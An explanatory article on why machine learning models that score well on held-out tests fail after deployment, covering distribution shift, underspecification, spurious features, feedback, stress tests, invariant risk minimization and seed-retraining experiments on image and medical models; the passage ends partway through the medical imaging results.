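# Why machine learning models that pass their tests fail after deployment: underspecification, distribution shift, confounding and feedback

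## What a held-out test certifies and how deployment can break it

Supervised machine learning fits a computer program to examples with known answers so that the program can supply answers for new cases. Each example pairs an *input*, such as an X-ray or a loan application, with a *label*, such as a diagnosis or a record of repayment. The fitted program is the *model*. The *pipeline* is the whole procedure that produces the model, including the data, the architecture (the general form of the model), the training settings and the testing. Developers usually judge a model by a *held-out test*. They set aside some of their data at random, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the data they set aside.

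Many models that do well on this test fail in use. The failures have several causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Understanding what the test measures helps to tell the causes apart.

### What the test measures

The *training distribution*, written P(X, Y), gives the probability of each combination of an input X and a label Y at the place and time the developers gathered their data. X-ray archives from two hospitals with different patients and machines are samples from different distributions.

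Developers want a model's *expected error*, its average error over everything the training distribution could produce. They cannot observe that, so they estimate it by the *empirical error*, the average over the held-out examples:

empirical error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of held-out examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers.

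*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the conditions for this estimate to be valid. The held-out data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* calculates how many are enough. The standard deviation of a measured error rate is at most √(0.25/n), so with 10,000 examples two standard deviations are at most 0.01. A developer with that many held-out images can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is within one percentage point of the measured rate. A stricter bound, which does not assume a very large sample, requires about 15,000.

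That confidence applies to one model and one test. A team that scores twenty models on the same images and keeps the best may well keep one whose score was partly luck. If the team also designs each new model after seeing the last one's score, information about the test leaks into the design, and the images no longer count as unseen.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a Google study by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), describes a held-out test's result as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the contract covers only aggregate performance, a model that passes a flawless test can still fail badly on a small group of patients. The contract also doesn't cover data from a different distribution. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example. If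 everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, new photographs would look the same as before and wouldn't reveal the swap, but a previously perfect classifier would be wrong every time.

### Three ways for the data to change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways, and the usual vocabulary comes from asking which piece has changed:

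P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the input. Likewise, P(Y) is how often each label occurs, and P(X | Y) is the probability of each input given the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the standard definitions, and *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives everyday examples.

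In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and users then give it cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model has not been trained on drawings.

In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Influenza causes the same fever and cough in January as in July, but far more of a clinic's patients have it in January. A model that learned the summer rate will underestimate the chance of influenza in January.

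In *concept shift*, also called concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system's word choice can be right in one region and wrong in another.

The type of shift determines what data developers need to repair the model. Under covariate shift, they can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs, which requires only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. This method fails if the new setting contains inputs that never occurred in training. Under label shift, developers can estimate the new label rates from the model's outputs, provided the model is reasonably accurate and they know which labels it tends to mix up. Under concept shift, they usually need to collect new labels.

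Real changes in data rarely fit one definition. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls covariate shift and label shift the most popular assumptions about how data change, but reports the criticism that neither alone suffices for common tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examined 172 pairs of training and target data from 8 tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. The literature deals mostly with covariate shift, so research may have focused on the wrong kind. In the same study, training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

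*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers a reason why tables differ from images. People label pictures consistently across sources, so mostly the inputs change. Tables often lack important variables and hide *confounders*, factors that influence both the inputs and the labels, linking them without one causing the other. Two loan applicants may have the same age and income but live in towns with very different job markets. If the table has no column for the town, the same entries carry different risks in different places.

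### A lesion and a scanner tag

Knowing the kind of shift does not explain why a model with a good score was vulnerable to it. We need to distinguish four causes: *underspecification*, *structural conflict*, *external shift*, and *feedback* from the model's own use. The first two are easy to confuse, so an invented example shows the difference.

A hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, half of them from diseased patients. Every diseased patient's image shows a lesion, and no healthy patient's image does. The hospital also happens to send only its diseased patients to a scanner that prints a small tag in the corner of the image, so the tag matches the diagnosis too. One possible model detects the lesion and another detects the tag, and both score 100% on held-out images from this hospital. At a second hospital, which prints the tag on a random half of its images, the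 lesion model still scores 100%, but the tag model scores 50%, the same as chance.

A model could also predict disease if it finds *either* mark, or only if it finds *both*. Each rule is perfect at the first hospital and right 75% of the time at the second.

This is underspecification, because the pipeline could return any of these models and the held-out score gives no ground for choosing among them. More images from the same hospital would not help, since the rules agree on every image it produces. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. The hospital wanted a model that examines lungs, but its pipeline only required the model to agree with the diagnosis.

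The model that training produces can depend on details that nobody thought important, such as the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. It also depends on how easy each feature is to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, the fraction of examples in which it matches the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. The lesion and the tag have equal predictivity, but a crisp printed tag is probably more available than a faint shadow on a lung. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "simple" that would let them calculate availability in general.

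An experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) has the same design as the hospital example. The training images were collages of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a photograph of an object, and either tile was enough to predict the label. In the test images, one tile or the other was randomised. Standard networks relied mostly on the digits, the simpler of the two. Changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, could make the networks rely on either tile. The preference for the easy feature is therefore strong, but it comes from a design choice that developers can change.

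In another version of this example, the lesion matches the diagnosis in only 85% of images, because some lesions are too faint to see and some harmless scars look like lesions. The tag matches in 95%. If the two kinds of mismatch occur independently, and equally often among diseased and healthy patients, the marks disagree on 18.5% of images, made up of 14.25% where only the tag is right and 4.25% where only the lesion is right. When the marks agree, they are almost always correct. The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore always follows the tag, and no combination of the two marks beats 95%.

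| Setting | Rule | Held-out score, first hospital | Score where tags are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marks always match | Lesion | 100% | 100% |
| Both marks always match | Tag | 100% | 50% |
| Lesion matches 85%, tag 95% | Lesion | 85% | 85% |
| Lesion matches 85%, tag 95% | Tag | 95% | 50% |

This is structural conflict, in which the best possible held-out score requires a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting that matters. When the models tied, as happens in underspecification, the hospital could insist on one that ignores the tag without lowering its held-out score. Here it must give up 10 points on the held-out test to gain 35 at the second hospital, so a team that selects models by held-out score will reject the model that ignores the tag.

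D'Amour and colleagues cite a real case in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the ink added information, and the most accurate model on that data had to use it. In practice, the model would help doctors make that judgement, before any ink had been drawn.

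Confounding can cause the same problem before training starts. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recounts advice given to a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company took its diseased samples from patients and its healthy ones from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. A held-out test drawn from the same samples would have confirmed the excellent result.

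*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that separates the two causes. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. The tag fits this definition in the 85-and-95 case but not in the tie, where the lesion already gives the diagnosis and the tag adds no information. Whether a model benefits from using the tag also depends on how it is scored. If the tag matched only 70% of the time, the best yes-or-no rule would follow the lesion, but a model graded on the quality of its probabilities would still gain by using the tag.

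Structural conflict pushes every model from the pipeline towards the same defect, while underspecification lets models with equal scores fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues could therefore look for underspecification by retraining the same model and comparing the results. Underspecification also makes it harder to establish that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to the statistical test for whether one medical imaging model outperforms another, which increases the evidence needed to claim that it does.

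### Changes from outside and changes the model causes

Even the lesion rule can fail if radiologists at the second hospital stop counting small lesions as disease. In this case, called external shift, the model has not picked a wrong feature, and the first hospital's data contained no sign of the new definition. Milder versions are common. Traffic camera lenses wear and their images degrade, or a shop's recommendation system that worked well all winter keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas.

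The tag failures also involved a difference between hospitals, so a shift alone does not identify the cause. Telling the causes apart requires knowing what other models the developers could have built. In underspecification, another model with the same held-out score would have kept working after the move. In structural conflict, a model that kept working would have had a lower held-out score. In an external shift, such as the new definition of disease, any model that matched the old labels would have lost accuracy.

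Feedback differs in that the model's own use changes the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. The lender starts approving or refusing applicants based on their shoes. Applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, though they are no better able to repay. The pattern was real when the lender measured it, and the held-out test correctly confirmed it, but all the test data came from before applicants had a reason to change shoes. Researchers call prediction that changes its own outcomes or data *performative prediction*.

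### Measures of performance

Two models can have the same accuracy, the share of correct answers, and still differ in ways that matter to patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. At the second hospital, in the version where the lesion perfectly predicts disease, the "either mark" and "both marks" rules are both 75% accurate. Among 100 patients, 50 of them diseased, the "either" rule flags all 50 diseased patients and 25 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 67%. The "both" rule flags 25 diseased patients and no healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 100%.

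The clinical guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. A rule that is right for 85% of diseased and 85% of healthy patients has a positive predictive value of 85% when half the patients are diseased. When one patient in a hundred is diseased, it drops to about 5%, because false positives far outnumber true positives. Label shift alone causes this drop, with no change in sensitivity. Accuracy is also misleading at that prevalence, because a model that called everyone healthy would be 99% accurate.

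Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of having a disease, about 20% of them have it. A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse.

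In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged. But no estimate could then exceed 1%, so doctors who follow the often recommended threshold of 10% would not offer advanced surgery to anyone.

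Those 894 women came from a later period than the patients whose data the developers used to build ADNEX, so the study is an *external validation*, a test of a finished model on data from a place or time its developers did not use. Testing on a random held-out split is internal validation, and a high AUC there does not guarantee a high AUC in external validation.

### Stress tests

A *stress test* checks one required behaviour that the held-out test does not. D'Amour and colleagues describe three forms, and the hospital example shows what each can detect.

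A *stratified* evaluation divides the test data into subgroups and scores each one. Fairness researchers group people by characteristics such as skin type. In the 85-and-95 case, grouping the images by tag and diagnosis isolates the diseased patients without a tag, all of whom the tag rule misses. They make up only 2.5% of the images, so missing them barely lowers the overall score. In the perfect tie, this subgroup is empty, so a stratified evaluation can't reveal the failure.

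A *shifted* evaluation scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. The tester can add noise to the images, collect them by a different procedure or use a different instrument. A model that relies on the tag rule would score lower on images from the second hospital, but the average score would not show why, since a scanner that blurs images could cause the same drop.

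A *contrastive* evaluation compares a model's answers on matched inputs that differ in one respect. The tester erases the tag from an X-ray, or adds one, and leaves the lungs unchanged. The lesion rule gives the same answer for both versions, while the tag rule reverses its answer. This works on the first hospital's images even when the two rules agree on every original image, but only if the tester suspects the tag.

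## What theory proves about models with equal test scores

In the hospital example, the lesion rule and the tag rule had the same score on any set of X-rays from the first hospital. Theorists have proved more generally how much equally accurate models can differ, and under what conditions a model will keep working when the data change. Their proofs rest on assumptions that few real pipelines meet.

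### The near-optimal set

Let F be the class of models a pipeline could return, for example every possible setting of the weights in a neural network of a given design. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the models in F whose expected error on the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable. Problems arise when models in F* behave differently on other data.

Researchers also use a version based on empirical error. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it with a reference model f₀ that performs satisfactorily and a tolerance ε:

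near-optimal set = { f in F : empirical error of f ≤ empirical error of f₀ + ε }

The choice of ε depends on the application, and it can change the diagnosis. In the hospital's perfect tie, all four rules (lesion, tag, either, both) are in the set even when ε is 0. In the 85-and-95 version, with the tag rule as the reference, the lesion rule is in the set only if ε is at least 0.10. A team willing to lose ten points of accuracy can choose between the two rules, while a team that insists on the best score faces a structural conflict.

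Held-out error alone gives a pipeline no basis for choosing among the models in F*. The hospital's rules tied because they agreed on every image, but models that disagree on some inputs can also have equal expected error. In that case, a larger test only confirms the tie more precisely. Details such as the random seed determine the choice. The choice is arbitrary in that it is unrelated to what the developers need, but some models may be more likely to be chosen than others because training favors easy features.

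The statistician Leo Breiman described this situation in 2001 as the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many authors therefore call the near-optimal set a *Rashomon set*. A related term, *predictive multiplicity*, means that models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces the term to work by Marx and colleagues in 2020. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions vary most near the boundary between two answers, and that the variation disproportionately affects members of minority groups.

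Underspecification can occur without predictive multiplicity. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) notes that predictive multiplicity concerns disagreement between models on data from the training source, while the paper itself studies disagreement on other data. The hospital's tied rules never disagree at the first hospital, so an audit of predictive multiplicity there would find no problem.

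Teney and colleagues also define the *degree of underspecification*. It is the share of F, by volume, taken up by the largest group of models that have low training and validation error but disagree with each other on nearly every out-of-distribution input. The last condition is too strict to take literally. If two models both disagree with a third on nearly every yes-or-no question, they must agree with each other on most questions, so no such group can have more than two members. In their experiments, they used a looser condition and trained models to respond to different changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image.

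### An epidemic model with three futures

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SIR model, a standard model of epidemics that divides a population of size N into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately.

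The three pairs of values below all produce growth of 0.2 a day, which means that infections double about every three and a half days. The later course depends on R₀ = β × D, the number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when S has fallen to N/R₀. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

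peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | about 5% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | about 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | about 48% |

In a city of a million people, these forecasts range from about 45,000 simultaneous infections to about 480,000, so a health service that prepared for the lowest forecast would be overwhelmed if the highest proved correct.

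This tie is only approximate, unlike the one between the lesion and the tag, and later data will break it. But early on, when 0.1% of the population is infected, the growth rate has fallen to about 0.1976 in the first row and 0.1997 in the last, a gap too small to detect in ordinary case counts.

D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial epidemics from these equations and fitted β and D to the early infections. Their model therefore had exactly the right form, with only two numbers to estimate. The forecast still depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure, and some forecasts that matched the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which help to estimate D, and surveys of social contact, which help to estimate β.

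### Networks with equal error and different weak points

The epidemic model has two unknown numbers, whereas a neural network may have more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights can then fit the training data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network of this kind, called a *random feature model*:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

The first layer's weights, the matrix W, are random and stay fixed, and σ is the activation function. Training adjusts only the second layer's weights, θ. When several values of θ fit the data exactly, the analysis uses the smallest, which is also the one that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds if θ starts at zero.

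Suppose two developers draw W independently and train on the same data. As the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions go to infinity in fixed proportions, the two networks' errors on the training distribution become indistinguishable. However, their predictions differ nearly as much as is possible for two models with that error.

An adversary who knows the first network's W can choose a small vector that, when added to every test input, roughly triples that network's mean squared error but barely changes the second network's. A different vector would do the same to the second network. Tripling the mean squared error makes a typical mistake about 1.7 times as large.

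The result is exact for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a true relationship that is linear in the inputs. It also assumes that someone who has seen the weights chooses the small vector to point in the worst direction. There is no reason to expect a new hospital or a worn camera lens to shift the data that way, so the result proves that each network has a weak point but not that ordinary use will expose it. D'Amour and colleagues argue from experiments on real networks that modern pipelines have similar weaknesses under shifts that matter in practice.

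### Bounds based on the distance between distributions

An older line of theory tries to guarantee a model's performance on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source and the new distribution the target. Their simplest bound is:

target error ≤ source error + d₁ + difference in labelling

The last term is how much the correct labels differ between the two settings. The distance d₁ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the hospital's perfect tie, the largest gap is for the event that an X-ray has exactly one of the two marks, which never happens at the first hospital and happens half the time at the second, so d₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a model that makes no errors at the first hospital, the bound therefore only limits the error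 rate at the second to 100%.

This version has limited practical use, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every possible event, including ones that have no effect on the models in question. Their improved bound counts only events on which two models in the class disagree:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

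Here d is the narrower distance and λ is the lowest combined error of any single model in the class on the source and the target. The published bound adds a term for sampling error. For a class containing only the hospital's four rules, the source error is 0, ½d is 0.5, and λ is 0 because the lesion rule is perfect at both hospitals. The bound on target error is therefore 50% for every rule. This equals the tag rule's actual error, but the lesion rule makes no errors.

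Refining the distance cannot fix this, because the bound depends on the model only through its source error. Any two models with equal source error get the same guarantee, which has to be weak enough to hold for the one with the higher target error.

The bound is also hard to calculate. Developers cannot measure λ without labels from the target, which they usually lack. Calculating d requires a search over all pairs of models in the class, which is infeasible for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this general type and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They computed four bounds for networks that classified digits and X-rays. On both tasks, all four bounds were above 1, the highest possible error rate.

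Breitholtz and Johansson made some of the bounds tight by using part of the training data to choose a starting point and measuring how far the weights moved from it during further training. But they chose favourable conditions, assuming that P(Y | X) stays the same, which no statistical test can verify without target labels, and that every target input could also have occurred in the source. The hospital example breaks the second assumption, since no X-ray at the first hospital shows a lesion without a tag.

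### Learning from several environments

Data from several sources might separate the lesion from the tag when data from one source cannot. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of cows that mostly stand on grass and camels that mostly stand on sand. A classifier can do well by relying on the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, a training method could use that difference to discard the unstable link between cows and grass. Developers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data together.

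*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) keeps the sources apart as separate *environments*. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction:

minimise the sum over environments of Rₑ(w∘Φ), on condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

Rₑ is the expected error in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the condition with a quantity Y that has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂. The noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. IRM therefore keeps X₁ and drops X₂, even though X₂ improves the prediction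 in both environments. This protects the model if something later changes X₂ without changing Y.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments will be invariant across all environments if the relationships are linear and the training environments are sufficiently varied and numerous. The proof requires about d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. With 100 input dimensions and 10 features, that is 100 environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. They tried to prove a similar result for non-linear models but could not.

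Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM fails. In their model, each label produces some features whose relationship to the label never changes and others, called environmental features, whose averages vary between environments. All the features follow bell curves, and the developer has unlimited data from each environment. If the relationships are linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses environmental features can satisfy IRM's invariance condition and have lower error, so IRM selects it.

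For example, suppose two environmental features vary equally around their averages at two training hospitals. Among diseased patients, they average 2 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 2 at the second. Among healthy patients, the signs are reversed. Each feature's average changes between hospitals, but the sum averages 3 among diseased patients at both, so the same classifier based on the sum is best at both and IRM treats the sum as invariant. Adding a third hospital where both features average 1 would expose the problem, because the sum there averages 2. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but few developers have data from that many environments.

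For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is nearly optimal under the practical version of IRM's objective. It uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments, which include nearly all the training data. On all other inputs, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model. In a new environment that is different enough, almost every input falls in this second group, and the predictor is almost always wrong if the environmental features' links to the label have reversed strongly enough. This proves that the objective does not rule out such a predictor, but not that training would produce one.

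IRM's practical version replaces the strict condition with a penalty that is easier to compute, but the penalty can fail where the strict condition would work. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows this in a case with two yes-or-no features. The stable feature mismatches the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the unstable one mismatches it 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the environment. Two such environments contain enough information to identify every invariant predictor, yet the practical version relies on the unstable feature even more heavily than ordinary training does. Adding more environments in which that feature mismatches the label less than 28% of the time does not change the result.

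### What robustness to every shift requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. A model might become this robust without any method designed to find causes, but it would still have to learn about them.

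In their setting, a system observes some variables and chooses a decision, which for a classifier is the predicted label. A utility function scores the decision, and *regret* is how far the system's average score falls below the best possible. The shifts are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or moving it by a set amount. The system's inputs include which shift has occurred.

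An invented example shows how the reconstruction works. A system must guess whether a patient has influenza, and exposure to an infected relative gives 80% of people the disease. The system is told only that an experimenter will expose the patient with probability q and otherwise keep them free of influenza. The chance of influenza is then 0.8q, so an optimal system switches its guess to "influenza" when this chance passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the effect of exposure as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If exposure were common among people with influenza but did not cause it, forcing it on someone would leave their risk at the population's usual rate, and the switch would generally come at a different value of q. Richens and Everitt repeat this step with other mixtures, working back from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and so on.

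With zero regret, the procedure recovers the exact causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. With small regret, errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the procedure may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under these shifts.

The theorem matters for ordinary prediction because data from one source can show how often each input occurs with each label, but generally not whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Two models that assume opposite causal directions can fit the same data perfectly and give different predictions after an intervention. To guarantee that a predictor is robust to both covariate shift and label shift, developers need to know which model is right, so they need further assumptions or data from the new setting.

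The assumptions are demanding. The system must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe, and the mixtures of interventions can give a variable any distribution. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the proof excludes a negligible set of finely balanced cases. The proof also requires that the decision not affect the variables that determine the utility, which rules out feedback, such as the lender whose applicants changed their shoes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to systems whose actions change their environment.

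A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real systems must detect a shift from their inputs, whereas the system in the paper is given a description of it. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder, so any system that can do so must also have learned the causal model. The reply is correct, but it applies only to systems that succeed, and a system may be unable to infer the shift from its observations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the system is given this description and studies what it must store in memory when it has only its own past observations and actions.

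The post's other objection is to the phrase "world model". An observer can reconstruct a causal graph from a system's decisions, but that does not show that the system contains such a graph or uses one to decide. The reconstruction also depends on which variables the observer chose to describe the environment. These points limit what the theorem implies about a network's inner workings, but they do not affect its claim about the information in the network's behaviour.

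A hospital buying a diagnostic model will find the theorem's contrapositive most useful, which is that a model whose behaviour lacks the causal information must do badly under some shift in the set. The hospital can't tell from the theorem which shift that is or how likely it is to meet it. A model can also keep working after one particular change without a full causal account. For example, the lesion rule works at the second hospital without any information about why the first one sent its diseased patients to a certain scanner.

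None of these proofs measures the near-optimal set of a network in commercial use. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in such a set is generally intractable. Real pipelines also use techniques such as early stopping, which ends training before the error on the training data reaches its minimum, and D'Amour and colleagues note that these are hard to include in a theoretical analysis. Researchers have to train several equally accurate networks and compare them to find out how much they differ.

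## Retraining the same model with a different random seed

D'Amour and colleagues compared retrained copies of the same model in pipelines for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records, and ran a related experiment on genetic data. In every field, models with nearly equal held-out scores behaved differently under stress tests. The differences ranged from large to barely larger than chance would produce.

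### The protocol

The experimenters train the same architecture on the same data repeatedly, each time changing something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores, which places them in the near-optimal set, and then run all of them on one or more stress tests.

Copies that score the same on the held-out test but differently on a stress test suggest underspecification, because a structural conflict would push every copy towards the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues ran three checks before drawing that conclusion.

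They first measured how much stress-test scores varied, compared with the variation in held-out scores or the differences between competing architectures. They then checked whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, mostly using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that the models were not really tied and that a developer could find the better ones from their held-out scores.

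Finally, they looked for signs that the differences were systematic, because a small test set can make equally good models look different by chance. In several cases, they calculated the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce at least as much variation as they observed. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### Photographs

In the first experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their seeds. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

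The team also took BiT, a larger model that Google had already trained on 300 million images, and *fine-tuned* 30 copies of it. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task.

One stress test, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet test photographs that have been artificially damaged, for example by blurring. The results here are for the most severe level of damage. The other test, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

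| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies had a spread more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on the held-out test set. A copy one standard deviation below the average would recognise 17.3% of the pixelated images, and a copy one standard deviation above it would recognise 22.1%. The spread was only 0.3 points on images with altered brightness, so how underspecified the model is depends on which behaviour the tester examines.

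Held-out accuracy did not predict which copies would do best on damaged images. For every type of damage, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the damaged images included zero. Among models of different designs and sizes, higher held-out accuracy usually does go with better results on damaged images.

However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the average ResNet-50 copy by 56 points, and none of the 50 seeds came close to avoiding this. BiT lost about 31 points, so a larger model with more training data helped far more than choosing a good seed could. BiT's copies still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

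The ObjectNet results were less dramatic. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.47 for BiT, so BiT's held-out scores were somewhat informative about its accuracy on ObjectNet. Chance probably doesn't explain the variation on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but the variation on ImageNet itself was about what chance would produce.

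On average, two ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

Developers often average the predictions of several copies to improve accuracy. Averaging raised accuracy on both the held-out data and the stress tests. On pixelated images, though, the average of all 50 copies was never as accurate as the best single copy, because it included copies that handle pixelation poorly. A developer needs a stress test to identify those copies.

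### Retinas and skin

The next model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Its developers intended it for places with few doctors, where clinics may use cameras that the training data didn't include. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies on images from four types of camera and tested them on images from a fifth.

The copies' AUCs varied more on images from the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. But a statistical test that accounted for this difference gave a p-value of 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

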